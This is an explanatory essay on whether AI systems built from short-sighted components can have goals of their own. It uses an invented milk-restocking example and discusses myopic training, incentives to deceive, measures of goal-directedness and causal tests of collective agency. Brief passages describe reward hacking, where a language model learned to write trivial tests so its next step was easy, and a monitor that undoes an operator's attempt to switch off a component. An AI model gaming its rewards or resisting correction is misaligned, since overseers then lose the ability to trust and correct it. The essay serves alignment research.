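# Whether systems of myopic AI components can have system-level goals of their own

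## Short-sighted components and the systems built from them

Developers often build an AI system out of several smaller programs, called components, with the outputs of some serving as inputs to others. In such a composite system, one component might read a customer's e-mail, another look up the order, and a third draft the reply. A component is myopic if its objective covers only its current step or task and gives no weight to what happens afterwards.

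AI safety researchers became interested in myopia because much of what they fear from an AI system involves trading away something now for a gain later. For example, a system might behave well during testing so that it can act freely after release. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the intuition that an agent that never makes such trades has no incentive to deceive anyone, then collects reasons the intuition may be wrong.

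Most of that discussion concerns a single agent. A further question is whether a composite whose components are all myopic can have a system-level goal, meaning an outcome that the behaviour of the whole is directed at, whether or not any component represents it. Otherwise the composite is an assembly, meaning that ascribing a single goal to the whole does not help an observer predict its behaviour.

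### An invented example: the restocking system

A hypothetical shop uses four programs to restock its shelves. The owner's specification, a statement of the state the owner wants, is that twenty cartons of milk are left at closing time. Each evening, a forecaster predicts how many cartons customers will buy the next day and is scored on the error in that prediction. A planner uses the forecast and the stock count to choose an order for delivery before opening. The order must be large enough to meet the specification, and the planner is scored on the order's cost. An executor places the order with a supplier. A monitor checks every minute whether the other three programs are running and restarts any that have failed.

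Suppose the shop has 30 cartons and the forecast is 45. The planner needs 35 more to end the day with 20 (30 + 35 − 45 = 20), and it looks for the cheapest way to buy them. The van breaks down before delivering any, so the shop sells out and the next evening's count is zero. With an unchanged forecast, the planner orders 65, and a day later the shop again has 20 cartons left at closing time. No component kept a record of the lost delivery, and none has a term in its objective for next week's stock.

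### Three senses of "myopic"

Writers use the word for at least three different limits, and a component can be short-sighted under one of them and far-sighted under another.

In the strictest sense, a myopic component's objective covers only the current step. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, the usual objective is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps, and the discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much those later rewards count. With γ = 0, only r₀ remains. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines myopic optimisation this way and proves which incentives it removes. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. An ordinary learner has this incentive on every later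 state and reward, while a myopic one has it only on those of the present step. A planner that minimised a whole year's costs might over-order in January to earn a loyalty discount in June, but the shop's myopic planner gains nothing by doing so.

One of their experiments shows the difference in a language model. The model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, with a reward at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike their one-step method, taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial, which made the second step easy.

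A myopic component can still get foresight from outside. In the *MONA* method, an overseer adds to each reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later, so a program that optimises a single step acts on the overseer's view of the long term. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that myopic training can unintentionally produce a policy that works over longer horizons, much as models that learn to predict the next word come to write coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition for a similar reason, since the training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. Whether a component is myopic depends on the objective it ends up with, and its training history is only evidence about that objective.

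In a looser sense of myopia, a component's objective extends to the end of an episode, such as a game of chess or one conversation, when it receives a reward. The component may plan as far ahead as it can within the episode. A planner scored on a week's costs could buy more than it needs on Monday to avoid an expensive delivery on Thursday, but it would still give no weight to the week after.

It can be hard to say where an episode ends. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between the intuitive episode, which is whatever unit the designers call an episode, and the incentivized episode, beyond which training puts no direct pressure on the model to optimise. In his example, an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. He reports that Krueger and colleagues (2020)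 tested this and found that simple agents using policy gradients, a common learning method, learn to take the point. Q-learning, another method, in theory ignores rewards from later episodes, but under some settings it learned to give. Even a correctly drawn boundary limits only the training pressure, and not necessarily the model's goals. Carlsmith notes that a model rewarded for gold coins collected within ten minutes could learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, because that goal may do just as well in training.

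An agent's reasoning can also lead it to act as if later episodes mattered to it, even if its objective covers only the current one. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor, a copy of itself, made the same choice it is about to make. It then expects a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, so it refrains, as if it cared about its successor. This takes much more reasoning than a milk forecaster does, but it matters for components that are themselves capable language models.

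In the third sense, the limit is on the task, which has a fixed budget and a fixed end. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The term comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes that general AI could take the form of many such services. The shop's executor fits the description if it has, say, ten minutes and three attempts to place an order. This kind of limit caps effort but does little to restrict how far ahead the component looks. A service with one hour to draft a ten-year lease still has to consider all ten years. It is a myopic component only if its objective also ends with the finished draft and gives no weight to whether anyone signs it.

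### Pipelines, hierarchies and service networks

How much a composite can do with short-sighted parts depends on what they pass to one another.

In a pipeline, the designer fixes the order of the steps in advance, and the components pass on their outputs. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, calls the simplest version prompt chaining, in which one language model's answer goes into the text that the next one receives. *Optimas* (2025) gives the general form as a graph of arrows without loops. Component k computes yₖ = Cₖ(outputs of its parents; vₖ), where its parents are the components with arrows leading to it and vₖ stands for its own settings. The user also defines a global reward, which scores only the final output, and the aim is to find the settings that maximize the average reward. So a designer can shape a whole pipeline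 towards one overall result while each component still works only with its parents' outputs. The shop's forecaster, planner and executor form such a pipeline, with the monitor alongside it.

In a hierarchy, a manager component, often called an orchestrator, splits a task into subtasks and writes prompts for its workers, which return their results. In the variant that Weber calls planner-executor, the workers also return feedback, and the manager revises its plan and delegates again until it has the desired result. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the workers in a hierarchy as idle until the central controller assigns them something. In the design in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the workers also cannot communicate with each other. They write to a shared memory, but only the orchestrator reads it, using it to rebuild the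 state of the task at every step.

In a system with an orchestrator, the workers can be arbitrarily short-sighted because the orchestrator and its memory keep track of the overall task. If the orchestrator plans far ahead, that planning is an obvious possible source of a system-level goal. Such a goal is harder to explain in a hierarchy where the orchestrator also plans only as far as the next subtask.

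A service network has no manager. Each component offers a limited job to any other that requests it, and the components can do much of their coordination through shared memory. The classic method is the blackboard, a workspace that all the components can read and write. Weber also lists voting and auctions as coordination methods. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes agents that claim work from a queue, see what their peers are doing, and build on or correct earlier findings by adding to a common record.

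*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes centralized from decentralized systems by which agents can communicate with each other. In a centralized system, agents exchange messages only with an orchestrator. In a decentralized system, every agent can communicate with every other. A hybrid system has a central orchestrator and a few links between peers. With ten agents, including the orchestrator if there is one, a centralized system has nine links and a decentralized system has 45. According to Weber, who relies on published case studies from a single software platform, central control was the usual choice in practice in 2025.

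Shared memory matters because it outlasts the tasks of the components that use it. A component can write a line and shut down, and that line may influence a different component the next week. In the shop, the stock on the shelf serves as shared memory. Within one evening, information passes from forecaster to planner to executor without looping back, but tonight's order changes tomorrow's stock count, which the planner reads. This is how the lost delivery affected the planner.

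### Three levels of correction

Correction means that an operator stops the system, replaces part of it or changes its task. These are three separate jobs for the shop's owner.

The smallest change is to replace a part, such as swapping the forecaster for a better one. With language models this can be simple, since an agent's prompt defines its behaviour and the model that processes the prompt is, as Weber puts it, in principle interchangeable. But if the owner switches off the old forecaster, the monitor restarts it, because its check does not distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a crash. The owner has to change the monitor's list first. Weber treats supervising agents, such as those that block unsafe outputs, as additions that leave the architecture unchanged. The shop's monitor also leaves the flow of orders unchanged, but it adds a step to replacing a component.

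Changing the specification changes the wanted state, for example from twenty cartons of milk at closing time to five or none, while all four programs keep running. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) give the role of specifying the task to the human user, who supplies the task description, clarifies it along the way and authorises actions that need approval. The shop stores its target number in one place, so the planner uses the new one the same evening. In a service network, several components might hold copies of the old number, and the owner would have to find them all.

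To stop the whole system, an operator has to switch off every component, starting with the monitor, and cancel any order the supplier has already accepted. A pipeline has a first step to block, and a hierarchy has an orchestrator to shut down. A service network may have no comparable place to intervene, and some of its services may also be working for other customers.

A composite system can allow one kind of correction and hinder another. For example, the restocking system accepts a new specification but undoes a careless attempt to replace the forecaster. We therefore need to ask separately at each level whether a system would have a reason to avoid correction.

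### From the parts to the whole

The forecaster in the restocking system looks one day ahead, and the other three programs are similarly short-sighted. Concluding from this alone that the system pursues nothing beyond tomorrow would be the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole has a property merely because its parts do. One person may be able to lift each part of a lorry separately but not the whole lorry. The inference does hold for some properties (if every part is steel, so is the lorry), so applying it to short-sightedness requires an argument that short-sightedness is one of them. Equally, the fact that short-sighted parts could form a far-sighted system is no evidence that a given set of them does.

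*Institutional AI* (2026) rejects the inference from parts to whole in the case of safety: "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." The same dispute arose over foresight in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a system which designs a machine with coherent effects over hours and days is doing far-sighted work, regardless of its internals; its transistors contain no models of the future either. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, stated the principle that seemed to underlie this argument, in wording Yudkowsky endorsed: if a plan succeeds in bringing about chosen distant effects, something must have reasoned about distant effects, so either some part was not myopic or the parts together form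 a reasoner that is not. Hubinger agreed, but replied that he was proposing a single optimiser whose objective concerns only its own next action, not an assemblage of parts.

That exchange is about plans, but a system can restock a shelf after a lost delivery without a plan for the following week. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on what a system needs in order to have one, and writers on composite systems also disagree about whether the system as a whole has goals.

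One answer is that a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a learning program with two halves, neither of which maximises the reward, although the whole program seems to. Miehling and colleagues likewise hold that system-level agency can emerge from much simpler agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists goals that no single agent has among the risks of large agent populations.

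Drexler argues instead that a system of AI services is not equivalent to an agent that maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score for how good it is. In his view, even a system of rational agents need not maximise such a function, and a group of agents is structured differently from a single agent.

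## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Even if Drexler is right about utility functions, a network of services might still have a goal, because having a goal may take much less than maximising a utility function. Most of the criteria that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed for having a goal concern only what a system does, so an observer can apply them to a composite as a whole without looking inside its components.

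### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system has certain beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what a sensible agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from physics and with predicting from a design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. The intentional stance is most useful when the other two take too much work. For example, people playing against a chess program can expect it to take an undefended queen, even though few of them can follow its calculations.

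In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung builds a minimal definition on this idea. A system is goal-directed if there are states of its body or surroundings that it aims for in many kinds of situation and seeks to maintain when something disturbs them. "Aims for" means only that describing the system this way helps people predict, understand or control it. Bacteria meet the definition because they reliably avoid harmful conditions, while a table does not. Dung also excludes pocket calculators, because there is no state that a calculator continually seeks out or maintains. Yet "it is trying to give the right answer" predicts a calculator's display almost perfectly, so even his account seems to require something more than successful prediction.

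An observer who can predict a group of programs by treating it as one agent does not have to find the goal in any single program. But the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects that this stance works only if we already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have. We know this for people and chess programs, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. For a composite system, the obvious first guess is that it pursues the goal its owner specified, but that guess helps little if the system has come to pursue something else.

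### Persistence, plasticity and small targets

Dung's definition combines persistence and plasticity, two properties that philosophers of biology often treat separately. Persistence means returning to the same end after a disturbance, and plasticity means reaching that end from many different starting points. A homing pigeon shows persistence if it corrects its course after a gust of wind, and plasticity if it can find its loft from any town in the county.

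Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses these properties to define optimisation. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, then repeatedly finds the slope of (x² − 2)² and moves x a little way downhill, until the slope is almost zero. If someone changes x from 1.3 to 1.9 while the program is running, it continues from 1.9 and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after interference like this.

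A team building a house is a larger example. If a visitor removes a wall overnight, the builders put up a new one in the morning. Billiard balls fail the test because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite also fails because it stays in whatever orbit a push gives it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back water that gets out.

Flint asks whether a whole system optimises rather than which part does the optimising. A person needs a liver to earn money, but he thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. We can therefore check whether a network of services reliably moves towards some outcome before we know which services are responsible.

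The essay compares optimising systems in three respects. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual and easy to retarget, since changing a few numbers in its memory changes where it puts the vase. A tree has no separate part that makes the rest grow, and changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in every cell. A composite that stores its specification in one place is easy to retarget, like the robot, while a service network with many copies of the specification is closer to the tree.

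The definition is broad. Even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, though only weakly, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. *Defining optimization* points out that people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, which a ball in a valley is not. Meeting the definition is therefore weak evidence that a composite has the kind of goal that worries safety researchers. But the definition does give us a category between Drexler's services and full agents. A program that recognises faces is an AI service but not an optimising system. A composite could be an optimising system without being an agent, as a tree is.

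### Ngo's six traits, and groups

Ngo's own criteria are more demanding because they concern how a system arrives at its behaviour. He lists six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones
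- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time ahead
- coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best
- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it routes drivers around congestion. Ngo does not claim that the list is complete. A system can score highly on some traits and poorly on others.

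He also thinks that the list can apply to groups, because the six traits need not all be in a single neural network. But the group's score may not follow simply from its members' scores. If the members were trained mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be a goal-directed agent, even if no member is much of an agent alone. Competition during training would make the group less coherent and might teach its members to seek influence in order to beat one another. A group of specialists could be much more agentic than any one of them.

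Ngo gives humanity's conquest of the planet as an example of a group achieving something that nobody planned. The conquest took millennia, but it needed only many people trying to expand their own influence over a short period. Humanity scores badly on coherence here because people had no common plan to unite behind. So on Ngo's criteria, a large cumulative effect does not show that a group is a goal-directed agent.

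### Why some utility function fits any behaviour

It might seem simpler to ask whether there is a utility function that the composite maximises. Unfortunately, the answer is always yes.

This point comes from a debate about coherence arguments. These start from theorems showing that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some people concluded that a highly intelligent AI system must therefore have goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates a reply by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which builds on an observation that others had made before him. Take any system and let h be everything that has happened so far. Then define:

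U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can give the highest possible score to whatever a system does at every step. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises such a function perfectly, and so does any collection of unrelated programs. Every system also maximises a constant function, whatever it does, because if every outcome has a utility of 5, no action is better than any other.

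Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI systems, but he considered this a prediction about people and their incentives, which could not be derived from the theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that being a maximiser of some function does not make a system goal-directed. It argues, however, that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. The twitching robot maximises some utility function, but modelling it that way is not useful, because you would have to know every twitch before you could write the function down, and you would then learn nothing new from it.

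To be useful, a description of a system's goal must contain less information than a full record of its behaviour and still predict some of that behaviour. One way to ensure this is to define the goal over outcomes and leave out the system's own actions. Another is to penalise complicated utility functions. In either case, a goal inferred from a composite system's behaviour in March should help predict its behaviour in April.

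### Measuring the gain in prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, sees whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. MEG measures how far the mouse's behaviour is directed at getting the cheese.

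The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose which variables count as decisions (here, the mouse's move) and a candidate utility function U (here, +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it).
2. For each level of average utility that is possible, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The result is a family of imaginary mice, all with the same goal but with different levels of competence.
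3. Find the member of this family that best predicts what the real mouse does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that treats all the actions as equally likely.

In symbols, where π is the system's actual policy and Π is the family from step 2:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D stands for the variables that directly influence a decision, |dom(D)| is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, the members of the family have the form

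π*(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where s is the situation and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the imaginary mouse moves at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose there is one choice between a good action and a bad one, and the system takes the good one with probability p. The best-fitting member of the family also takes it with probability p. Using logarithms to base 2, its average accuracy is p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is minus the entropy of the choice, H(p). The random guess has an accuracy of log₂(1/2) = −1. Subtracting gives

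MEG = 1 − H(p) bits.

If the system takes the good action half the time, H is 1 and the score is 0. At 90 per cent, H is about 0.47 and the score is about 0.53. At 100 per cent, the score is 1. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is about 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1, because the measure reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and reliably missing the cheese by accident is as unlikely as reliably getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying by a sign would give this mouse a negative score, but they use the unsigned version. Anyone applying the measure to a composite system should therefore check whether the system is pursuing the outcome or avoiding it.

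The constant utility function is not a problem for this definition. If all actions have the same expected utility, the formula for π* gives them equal probabilities whatever β is, so the prediction is never better than the random guess and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the definition is too permissive because every strategy is optimal in a version of the example with no cheese. They accept in a footnote that the score is 0, but reply that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but every behaviour should score 0 when nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese.

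MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for pursuing the true reward also fell when they gave optimal agents easier tasks by enlarging the goal area. When more policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. A composite system with an easy goal will therefore get a low score even if it never fails.

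The formula sums over a set of decisions, so it can include the outputs of several components. The score then applies to their joint policy, the combined rule by which they act, whatever their individual objectives are. If we also want to model the components as a single decision-maker, this simpler model must predict the same effects of interventions as the detailed one, a property called causal abstraction.

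The measure requires a candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues relax this requirement by searching over many utility functions at once, but someone still has to choose the variables those functions depend on. For a system that follows instructions, those variables have to include the instruction. The observer must also be able to try out other policies in the system's environment, so a log of a service network's past behaviour is not enough.

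### Reactive and anticipatory pursuit

Apart from Ngo's, none of these criteria separates a system that responds to trouble from one that prepares for it.

A thermostat set to 19 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on. This is reactive pursuit, which means returning to an outcome after a disturbance without forecasting disturbances. The thermostat shows persistence and plasticity, but it does not heat the room in advance of a hard frost.

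A route planner can engage in anticipatory pursuit, which means choosing actions now because of a forecast of what would later help or hinder the outcome. It might predict a traffic jam forty minutes ahead and direct the driver off a motorway that is still clear. We can test for this by changing the forecast, for example with a false report that a bridge is closed. The planner changes the route straight away, whereas a purely reactive system would carry on until it reached the bridge.

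Dung draws a related distinction between two ways of controlling behaviour. In goal-directed control, a system represents the outcomes of its actions and their value, then picks the action with the highest expected value. In habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, without representing the outcomes. Habits can look like foresight, as when a heating program learns to start early on clear, still evenings because this has worked before, even though it contains no forecast of frost. If the owner insulated the house, the habit would continue until further training changed it, while a system that calculated outcomes could adjust as soon as it had the new information.

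A system can anticipate without having a distant goal. A route planner, for example, plans only as far as the destination and can ignore the next journey.

### The restocking system under each criterion

The criteria disagree about the restocking system, whose four programs together keep twenty cartons of milk on the shelf at closing time.

The intentional stance predicts the system's behavior quite well. Someone who knew nothing about the programs, but assumed that the system was trying to have twenty cartons left, would correctly expect a large order after the shelf was empty. The owner can predict the order just as well with arithmetic: 20 plus the forecast minus the stock, or nothing if the result is negative. The two predictions differ when the usual methods of getting milk fail. If every supplier were closed, a shopkeeper who wanted milk might drive to a supermarket, but the executor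 is designed to make three attempts and stop, so assuming that the system wants milk would give the wrong prediction.

The system also shows persistence and plasticity. It recovered from the lost delivery within a day of placing the next order, and it could recover from much more unusual starting points. With 200 cartons in stock and sales of 45 a day, the planner would order nothing for four evenings while the stock fell to 155, 110, 65 and finally 20. This makes it an optimising system by Flint's definition. The programs are clearly separate from the shelf, and the owner can retarget the system by changing one number. The system would not recover if the supplier stopped delivering, so that case lies outside its basin of attraction.

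The system does much worse on Ngo's traits. It has no model of itself beyond the monitor's list of programs. It shows a little consequentialism, because it compares orders by their expected results. But each of its plans is a single order, and its scale is one shelf for one day. It is fairly coherent, because the programs rarely work against each other. It can change the size of an order but not much else.

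To calculate MEG, suppose the supplier offers sixteen order sizes, from 0 to 75 cartons in steps of five. Suppose also that the forecast is always 45 and always correct, and that U is 1 if there are exactly twenty cartons at closing time and 0 otherwise. Each evening there is one best order, and the system always chooses it. If we score each evening separately, the system gets log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the maximum.

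A standing order for 45 cartons a day, regardless of stock, also scores 4 bits as long as nothing goes wrong, because 45 is then the right order. But if spillage or a missed delivery changes the stock on half of the evenings, so that 45 is the wrong order, the score falls to 4 + ½ log₂(1/2) + ½ log₂(1/30), or about 1.05 bits, while the restocking system still scores 4. To distinguish a system that pursues an outcome from a routine that happens to produce it, an observer has to disturb the system or wait for something else to disturb it.

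The owner can cause a similar drop by changing the specification from twenty cartons to five halfway through the period. The goal of twenty cartons then predicts the restocking system's orders only half the time and scores 1.05 bits. The goal of matching the current specification still scores 4 bits, so it is clearly the better description over the whole period.

However, MEG does not identify which program has the goal. If we hold the other three programs fixed and treat the forecast as the only decision, there will be twenty cartons at closing time only if the forecast is accurate. The forecaster therefore gets the maximum score for pursuing twenty cartons, although its objective is only to reduce its prediction error. Flint's warning about the liver applies here too.

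The system combines anticipatory and reactive pursuit. If the forecaster predicts a busy Saturday, the planner orders more on Friday evening. Neither program could do this alone, because the forecaster has no target for the shelf and the planner makes no forecast. So a composite can be anticipatory even if no single component is. But the system only reacts to lost deliveries. If the drivers announced a strike for Thursday, it would not order extra milk on Tuesday evening, and would respond only after the shelf was empty.

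### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses the model. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in a small grid may fit all three. The restocking system is ambiguous in the same way, since its behaviour fits both the goal of having twenty cartons at closing time and the goal of making sure the shop rarely runs out.

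They also argue that models like the one behind MEG work poorly for agents that influence each other. In their example, two mice choose where to go at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. The causal graph then contains a loop, so the usual calculation does not apply, and game-theoretic methods for such cases need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In a composite, programs exchange messages over time, so we can remove the loop by giving each message its own place in the graph. Heavy computation is harder to avoid, because the graph of a busy service network would be enormous. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method may be impractical for large problems.

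They also largely concede the point about the observer's choices. If we measure a system against its own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. If we leave out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Dung holds that the patterns of behaviour are objective, even though we have to adopt the intentional stance to see them.

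Once we fix the decisions, the outcomes, the candidate goal and the baseline for comparison, observers can calculate and check the gain in prediction. Under the same assumptions as before, the goal of twenty cartons scores 4 bits on an undisturbed evening, while the goal of having as many cartons as possible scores less than 0.1 bits. These scores depend on the choices we fixed, but that doesn't make them a matter of opinion, just as a car's speed isn't a matter of opinion because it depends on what we measure it against. The comparison is imperfect because physics has rules for converting speeds from one frame of reference to another, while there is no general rule for converting these scores.

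The choice of baseline matters especially for composites. MEG compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, which is easy to beat. Ascribing a goal to the restocking system predicts its behavior no better than the owner's line of arithmetic does. Whether a composite counts as an assembly may therefore depend on how much the observer already knows about its parts.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the later outcome. In their example, an agent with a goal for next week must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. In principle, then, we could rule out long-range goals in a composite system by showing that it is not directed at anything about tomorrow. This is difficult because "tomorrow" has to include every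 route by which tonight's actions could affect later outcomes. One of those routes may be a log of the actions themselves, and a utility function over that log can reward whatever the system did.

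## Testing whether several agents act as one

A high goal-directedness score for the joint policy of several programs is not enough to show that the programs are one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that starts with a detailed causal model in which every member of a group makes its own decisions. They then look for a simpler model in which one agent with one utility function replaces the members. If the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the members' circumstances, the group is a collective agent.

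Many philosophers of group agency require members to share intentions or understand one another's minds. This test requires neither, so it can apply to a composite system whose components know nothing about the whole. Possible collective agents include groups without a leader, such as an improvising jazz band, and groups whose members have different objectives, such as the buyers and sellers in a market.

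### Policies that respond to the world

A causal model is a set of variables with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In a model of the restocking system, arrows would run from the forecast and the stock count to the order, and from the order to the delivery. These arrows show that the order depends on the forecast, but not whether the planner would order differently if the supplier began to deliver only half of every order.

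To capture this, Jørgensen and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the ordinary variable from its inputs. The mechanism for the order is the planner's policy, and the mechanism for the delivery is the supplier's habit of sending all or half of what the shop ordered. Mechanisms can affect one another, so a change in the supplier's habit may change the planner's policy.

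*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, illustrates this with Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler to keep his grass green. Replacing the grass with a type that needs less water changes the mechanism for the grass, so Mr Jones may adopt a new watering policy. Painting the lawn green for an afternoon would change only the value of an ordinary variable, and his policy would stay the same. The framework comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which distinguishes between changes made before and after agents choose their policies. Agents can adapt their policies only to changes made before they choose.

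With mechanisms in the model, it is possible to define an agent. Let c be a setting of all the mechanisms except the component's own policy, and let π_c be the policy that the component has in that setting. The component is an agent with utility function U if

π_c is one of the policies π that maximise E[U | π, c], for every c.

Economists call such a policy a best response, because it does as well as possible given what everything else is doing. The condition "for every c" requires the component to have the right policy in circumstances that have never arisen as well as in the present ones.

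A constant utility function would still make every component an agent, which is the triviality problem again. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms, even when it receives the same inputs:

P(action | inputs) under c ≠ P(action | inputs) under c′.

Mr Jones meets this condition if he would water hardier grass less often, even when everything he can see is the same.

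When a model contains several agents, each agent's policy may depend on the others' policies. A solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are all best responses to one another. There can be more than one. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. They are in equilibrium if both go to the opera or both go to the football. In a third equilibrium, each independently goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3.

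### Replacing several agents with one

A modeller has to specify how to translate the detailed model into a simpler one. Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and no detailed variable can belong to two simple ones. The modeller may leave some detailed variables out. A function τ translates the values of the remaining variables, and a function ω translates changes to their mechanisms.

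The simple model is a valid abstraction if two ways of answering the same question always agree. One is to make a change i in the detailed model, work out what all the agents do, and translate the result. The other is to translate the change first and work out what happens in the simple model. In symbols,

P(τ(V) after change i) = P(V* after change ω(i)),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. This must hold for every change that ω covers and for every combination of such changes, including no change at all. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple model must give the same set of possible results.

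The requirement covers changes because models that fit the same past behavior can still predict different things about what would happen next. For example, a standing order and the restocking system look alike until something disturbs the stock.

A strong abstraction also requires that every change someone could make in the simple model correspond to at least one possible change in the detailed model. Otherwise, the simple model might describe how the agent responds to situations that nobody could bring about.

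### The actor and the critic

The paper's main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. Jørgensen and colleagues model a single step with two possible actions, 0 and 1. The action leads to one of two states, also numbered 0 and 1, and the state determines the probability that the reward is 1 rather than 0.

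Neither program's objective is to get the reward. If R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the action taken, the critic's utility is −(R − Y)², so it does best when its prediction is accurate, whether the reward is high or low. The actor's utility is Y, so it does well whenever the prediction is high, even if wrong.

Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic predicts

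q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ for action 0, and

q₁ = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁ for action 1.

The actor takes action 1 if q₁ is at least as high as q₀, and action 0 otherwise.

The simple model has one agent and no critic. The agent maximises expected reward by taking action 1 if that action's expected reward, (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁, is at least as high as the other action's, (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁. The critic's predictions equal these expected rewards, so the two models choose the same action for all values of s₀, s₁, r₀ and r₁. This is the core of the proof of Proposition 17, which states that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair and that its agent is a best-responder whose utility is the reward.

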